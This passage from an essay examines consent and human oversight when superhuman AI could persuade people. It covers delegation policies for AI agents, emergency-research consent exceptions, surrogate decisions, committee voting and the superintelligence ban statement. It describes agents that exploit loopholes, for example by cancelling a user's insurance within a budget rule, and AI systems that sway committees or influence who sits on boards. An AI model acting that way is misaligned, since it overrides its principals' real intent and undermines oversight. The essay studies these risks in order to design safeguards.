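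Early results are more modest. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that lets users set reusable limits on what an agent may do. The system approved 41.9% of the agent's actions based on consent users had already given, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to the ordinary method. At that rate, Ruth would still face 581 decisions a day, or about 290 hours of work. Her policies would have to cover 98.4% of decisions to cut that to eight hours.

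Broader policies save more time but reflect less precisely what a person wants in each case. Solove's example is an American law that once required separate consent for each disclosure of a video someone had watched. After Netflix lobbied Congress, it allowed a single consent to cover every video for two years. Someone happy to share most of what she watches may forget, when she agrees, about the few films she would rather keep private.

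*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) accepts that people can authorize a procedure instead of each decision, but it holds that consent in one area does not carry over to another, and that a person may no longer agree to a delegation that is still in force. Ruth's rule about groceries, for example, should not cover medicines, and it should expire unless she renews it.

A policy also has to apply to cases that nobody foresaw when Ruth approved it. Salerno and colleagues found that agents already do more than users asked while staying within their permissions. If Ruth tells her agent to "keep the house running for under £500 a month", it could cancel her insurance without breaking the rule. A more capable agent would find more such loopholes, and could have suggested the policy's wording itself. The policy therefore needs an interpreter other than the agent, with the power to rule that Ruth never agreed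 to an action even if her words allow it.

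## Institutions that authorize in place of individuals

Suppose Ruth crashes a car on a visit to Pittsburgh, and a helicopter crew finds her unconscious and bleeding heavily. The crew is taking part in a trial that tests whether giving patients plasma during the flight saves lives. She cannot consent, and there isn't time to explain the trial to her sister before treating her. American rules let the crew include her if a review board has authorized the trial in advance.

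If a superhuman system could control what individuals agreed to, a board, court or legislature might decide for them instead. Whether this would be better depends on where the institution gets its authority and whether it is harder to persuade than Ruth.

### Research on people who cannot be asked

The rules for such trials are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, which dates from 1996. In outline, the procedure works like this:

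1. Researchers show that patients face a life-threatening emergency, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the trial could directly benefit the people in it.
2. They show that consent is not feasible. The patients cannot give it, treatment cannot wait for a legal representative, and nobody can identify the patients beforehand.
3. They consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which patients will come, and they publish the trial's plans, risks and expected benefits.
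4. The review board decides, and a licensed doctor with no other part in the trial must agree.
5. During each emergency, researchers try to reach a legal representative who could consent. Failing that, they try to find a relative, who may object.
6. Afterwards, they tell the patient or her family as soon as feasible that she was in the trial and may leave it without penalty.

The FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), guidance from the US drug regulator, says that a community consulted about a trial cannot consent on behalf of its members, including patients who can't consent themselves. A board may approve a trial that part of the community opposes, provided it records its reasons. Some boards look for broader community support. At UT Health San Antonio, the board first approves a trial in principle, and final approval is likely if consultation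 then shows a positive consensus.

### How well consultation has worked

In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) collected surveys of 42,448 people from 27 trials. Of those asked each question, 86.5% would accept the trial in their community and 73.0% would join it themselves, but only 58.4% approved of research without consent in principle. The regulator has never specified how much approval is enough or which question matters most.

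The people surveyed also differed from the patients in trials. Black people made up 16.7% of American respondents but 29.3% of patients in American trials, and men made up 42.9% of respondents but 65.6% of patients. Groups with more Black or male respondents tended to be less supportive, so the surveys may have overstated approval among the people most likely to be enrolled in a trial.

The plasma trial was real, and Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) later interviewed 93 of its Pittsburgh patients and their relatives for *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*. None had heard of the trial through the consultation or known that they could opt out by wearing a special bracelet. Still, 90.3% were glad they or their relative had taken part, and only 8.6% would have opted out.

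This is reassuring, but later approval depends partly on the outcome. Before hearing the results, 88.2% agreed with the use of the exception in their own case. This rose to 94.6% when the interviewer told them that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 79.6% when they imagined that it had not. The interviews also missed many people who might have had complaints. Researchers completed interviews about only 70 of the 169 patients, and 32 people refused to take part.

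A more recent trial compared two common sedatives for patients who urgently needed a breathing tube. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys of 789 people, nine town halls and advertisements viewed 1.2 million times, at a cost of about $18,822 per site. In the surveys, 92% agreed with doing the study without consent or were indifferent. The researchers used people's comments to revise documents and staff training but did not count the changes, so the public's influence is hard to judge.

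Researchers can usually inform patients afterwards, though it can take weeks. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* reports that in a trial of estrogen for injured patients, researchers informed 47 of 50 patients or their representatives. This took 6.55 days on average and 51 at most. Nobody withdrew. But a patient who objects by then can only refuse to continue in the trial, because the treatment is already over.

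### Decisions by surrogates

If Ruth remained in a coma, her doctors would probably ask her sister to decide about further treatment. Under the standard of substituted judgment, her sister should choose what Ruth would have chosen, not what she herself thinks best.

Surrogates often misjudge what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) covers 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies and their surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a similar median accuracy of 71%, but it includes a study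 in which prior discussion was associated with greater accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule that predicts a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate again. The rule was right in 78.5% of the scenarios they could test, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios.

AI might do better than either. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on a patient's own data to predict what she would want. They report that an early prototype, which used other methods, was up to 70.6% accurate. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if Ruth's messages reveal what she wanted, her doctors can read them directly, and if they don't, the model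 will produce a plausible guess that isn't really based on her values. The objection is weaker if the evidence consists of many small clues that no doctor would have time to piece together.

Even a perfect predictor would not settle who should decide. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision gets made or who makes it. If only accuracy mattered, an accurate enough model should replace Ruth's sister as the decision-maker.

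Surrogates offer limited help against a persuasive seller, because they gain authority only when a patient loses competence, and Ruth is competent when she buys a car. If she let her sister decide for her, the seller could persuade her sister instead.

### Decisions that bind people who object

Someone who opposes an emergency trial can at least opt out by wearing a bracelet, if she knows that the bracelet exists. Other collective decisions don't let individuals opt out. If a town votes to add fluoride to its water, the people who voted against it get fluoride too.

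Requiring everyone's consent would make decisions that affect many people almost impossible. Suppose each person has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all 10,000 residents of a town agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Building a superhuman AI could affect billions of people, and if each had to consent, a single refusal would block it.

Estlund denies that the minority has consented just because the town has consented as a whole. Even if a collective could govern itself, its members would not be governing themselves, because each would still be subject mostly to other people's wills. On Estlund's account, democracy makes this subjection symmetrical rather than ending it, so that nobody has legal power over another person that the other lacks over them.

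### What could justify deciding for someone else

One possible justification is hypothetical consent, which a person would have given if asked. It seems to support treating Ruth in the helicopter, since most people would want treatment that might save their lives, but it cannot justify including patients who would have refused. In the surveys that Feldman and colleagues collected, 15.7% of people rejected joining the trial themselves. If patients had the same views, about the same share would have refused, and the crew could not tell which ones.

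Hypothetical consent is also a poor substitute when people can answer for themselves, as Ruth can when she buys a car. Relying on what she would choose if no superhuman system had influenced her would require her to trust someone's prediction, and the system itself might be the best predictor.

Perhaps the patients who would have refused ought to have agreed. Estlund's theory of normative consent makes a similar claim about authority. Hall (2024) explains in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* that, on this theory, people sometimes have a moral duty to consent to someone's authority. If they wrongly refuse, their refusal has no effect, and they are under that authority just as if they had consented.

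Suppose a nurse takes charge after a train crash and tells an uninjured passenger to carry stretchers. He says he doesn't accept her authority. On Estlund's view, he may be under it anyway, because he was wrong to refuse.

Hall objects that such cases can be explained without a duty to consent. The passenger has a duty to help the injured, and following the nurse may be the best way to do it. This gives him a reason to carry stretchers, but not to obey her about anything else. The objection seems right, and it matters more when the leader is a superhuman AI. If people had a duty to consent to whoever could best deal with an emergency, the AI could claim authority over everyone without persuading anybody.

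Estlund would resist that claim. In his work on democracy, he famously objects that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority. According to Hall, Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it makes better decisions than chance and is the only such procedure acceptable to every qualified point of view. Rule by experts might produce better decisions, but people could reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

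Hall replies that we need not identify experts, because we could exclude people who are clearly ignorant, and nobody could reasonably object to that. But politicians could write the test to exclude their opponents, so it seems reasonable to object even if some voters do know very little.

Democratic authority still differs from consent. If nine-tenths of Ruth's neighbours voted to give her £9,000 to the seller, she could object with good reason that a majority cannot waive her rights. The FDA takes the same position when it denies that a community can consent for its members. A legislature may tax her anyway, partly because the tax follows general rules that also bind the people who voted for it. This justifies some burdens she has not accepted, but it is much less clear that it justifies exposing her to a serious risk of death, even if everyone else faces the same risk.

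### Whether a group is harder to persuade

An institution might still protect Ruth if many people together made fewer mistakes than she would alone. The standard argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on whether to approve an AI system's proposal. Each votes independently and has the same chance of being right, which means approving a good proposal or rejecting a bad one. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

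| Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | about 98% |
| 55% | about 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 45% | about 16% |
| 40% | about 2% |

The group is much more reliable than its members if they are right more than half the time, and much less reliable if they are right less than half the time. If persuasion gradually reduced each member's accuracy from 60% to 40%, the group's accuracy would fall from 98% to 2%, which is close to a collapse.

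The majority's accuracy collapses more sharply in larger groups. With 10,001 voters, lowering each voter's chance of being right from 51% to 49% lowers the majority's chance from about 98% to about 2%. A referendum could therefore reach the wrong result because of a shift in individual judgement too small for most polls to detect.

A committee would also magnify AI's lead over expert human persuaders. Suppose 101 opponents of a proposal vote independently, and each has the same chance of changing her mind as opponents had in the experiments, which was 34% with the best group of humans and 48% with AI. The humans would win a majority in about 1 in 2,000 attempts, and the AI in about 34% of attempts.

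Even these figures are too optimistic, because a single persuader talking to every member would make the members' mistakes less independent. Suppose that in three-quarters of cases the persuader has no especially good argument, and each member is right 70% of the time. In the other quarter, it finds an argument that works on most people, and each member is right only 30% of the time. Each member is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right in only about 75% of cases instead of 98%. Adding members would not help, since they would hear the same argument.

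Hall argues that real democracies do no better than a coin flip, even without a superhuman persuader. Hall's reason is that people with different but reasonable values accept different reasons as good ones, so the majority has no reliable way to identify the correct ones. This seems too strong for questions on which people's values largely agree, such as whether a system is likely to kill them. But anyone relying on the jury theorem has to show that voters are right more than half the time, and Hall is right that this is not obvious.

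### How an institution could protect its judgement

A committee can take precautions that Ruth would struggle to arrange alone. It could hear from an opposing advocate, perhaps another AI system assigned to find flaws in the proposal. If this raised each member's accuracy from 40% to 55%, the majority's accuracy would rise from about 2% to 84%. But if both advocates were far too capable for the members to judge, the members might do no better than guess.

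Delay could also help, since AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded after about ten months in those experiments. A committee could vote twice, a year apart, without hearing from the system in between. Waiting would do harm if the proposal were good and urgent, and a capable system could make almost any proposal sound urgent. Emergency trials avoid part of this problem because consultation happens beforehand. At the five sites that joined the sedative trial later, consultation took about nine months, and no patient was waiting for the outcome.

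Giving each member a separate adviser would make their mistakes more independent, but only if the advisers differed from one another. If all 101 were copies of one model, an argument that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

The most practical protection may be to limit the system's access to committee members. A clerk could require it to submit one short document, forbid private conversations, and not tell it who will read the document. Restricting AI to short, slow messages removed its lead over champion debaters, and a committee could enforce such a rule far more easily than a car buyer could. The FDA's rules also guard against asking one board after another until one agrees. If a board refuses an emergency trial, the sponsor must send that board's findings to any other board considering a substantially equivalent trial.

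A committee could also require a supermajority, such as 68 of its 101 members. If each member had a 60% chance of wrongly approving a harmful proposal, the proposal would pass about 8% of the time, compared with 98% under majority rule. But if each had a 70% chance, it would pass about three-quarters of the time. The stricter rule therefore only raises the individual error rate at which the committee's protection collapses. It would also block about 92% of the good proposals that each member had a 60% chance of supporting.

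These precautions are easier to apply to a small board than to an electorate. Nobody can keep millions of voters from talking to AI systems for a year. But a small board has a weaker claim to speak for everyone, and an AI system could try to influence who sits on it or who writes its rules.

### Public approval before superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without broad public consent.

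Early signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at more than 50,000. A reader's comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, while 5% supported the current path of fast, unregulated development.

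Like the emergency research exception, the proposal requires both an expert judgement and contact with the public. But a review board may approve a trial despite public opposition, whereas the proposal would give the public a veto. The difference is reasonable because the emergency exception applies only when nobody can ask the patients in time, and there is time to ask the public about superintelligence.

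The statement does not specify how much support counts as "strong public buy-in", who should measure it, or whether the public means one country or the whole world. The emergency research surveys suggest that the wording of the question could decide the result. If the threshold were 70%, those trials would pass when the question was about people's own community and fail when it was about the principle.

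Critics can also object that majority support would not mean the minority had consented. If superintelligence carried a serious risk of killing everyone, the people who voted against it would face that risk too. Defenders can reply that developing it without a vote gives everyone even less say. A ban would also harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients who might have lived if AI had found a cure sooner. Either choice therefore imposes risk or harm on people who object, though a ban can usually be reversed, unlike extinction.

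Companies that want approval could also use persuasive AI to obtain it, so the timing of the vote matters. If the public voted only after a superintelligence existed, its answer might be as unreliable as Ruth's, and so might its answers in later votes on whether to give the system control of weapons or power grids. Voting beforehand would still expose people to persuasion by today's AI systems, but not by the system they were deciding whether to build.
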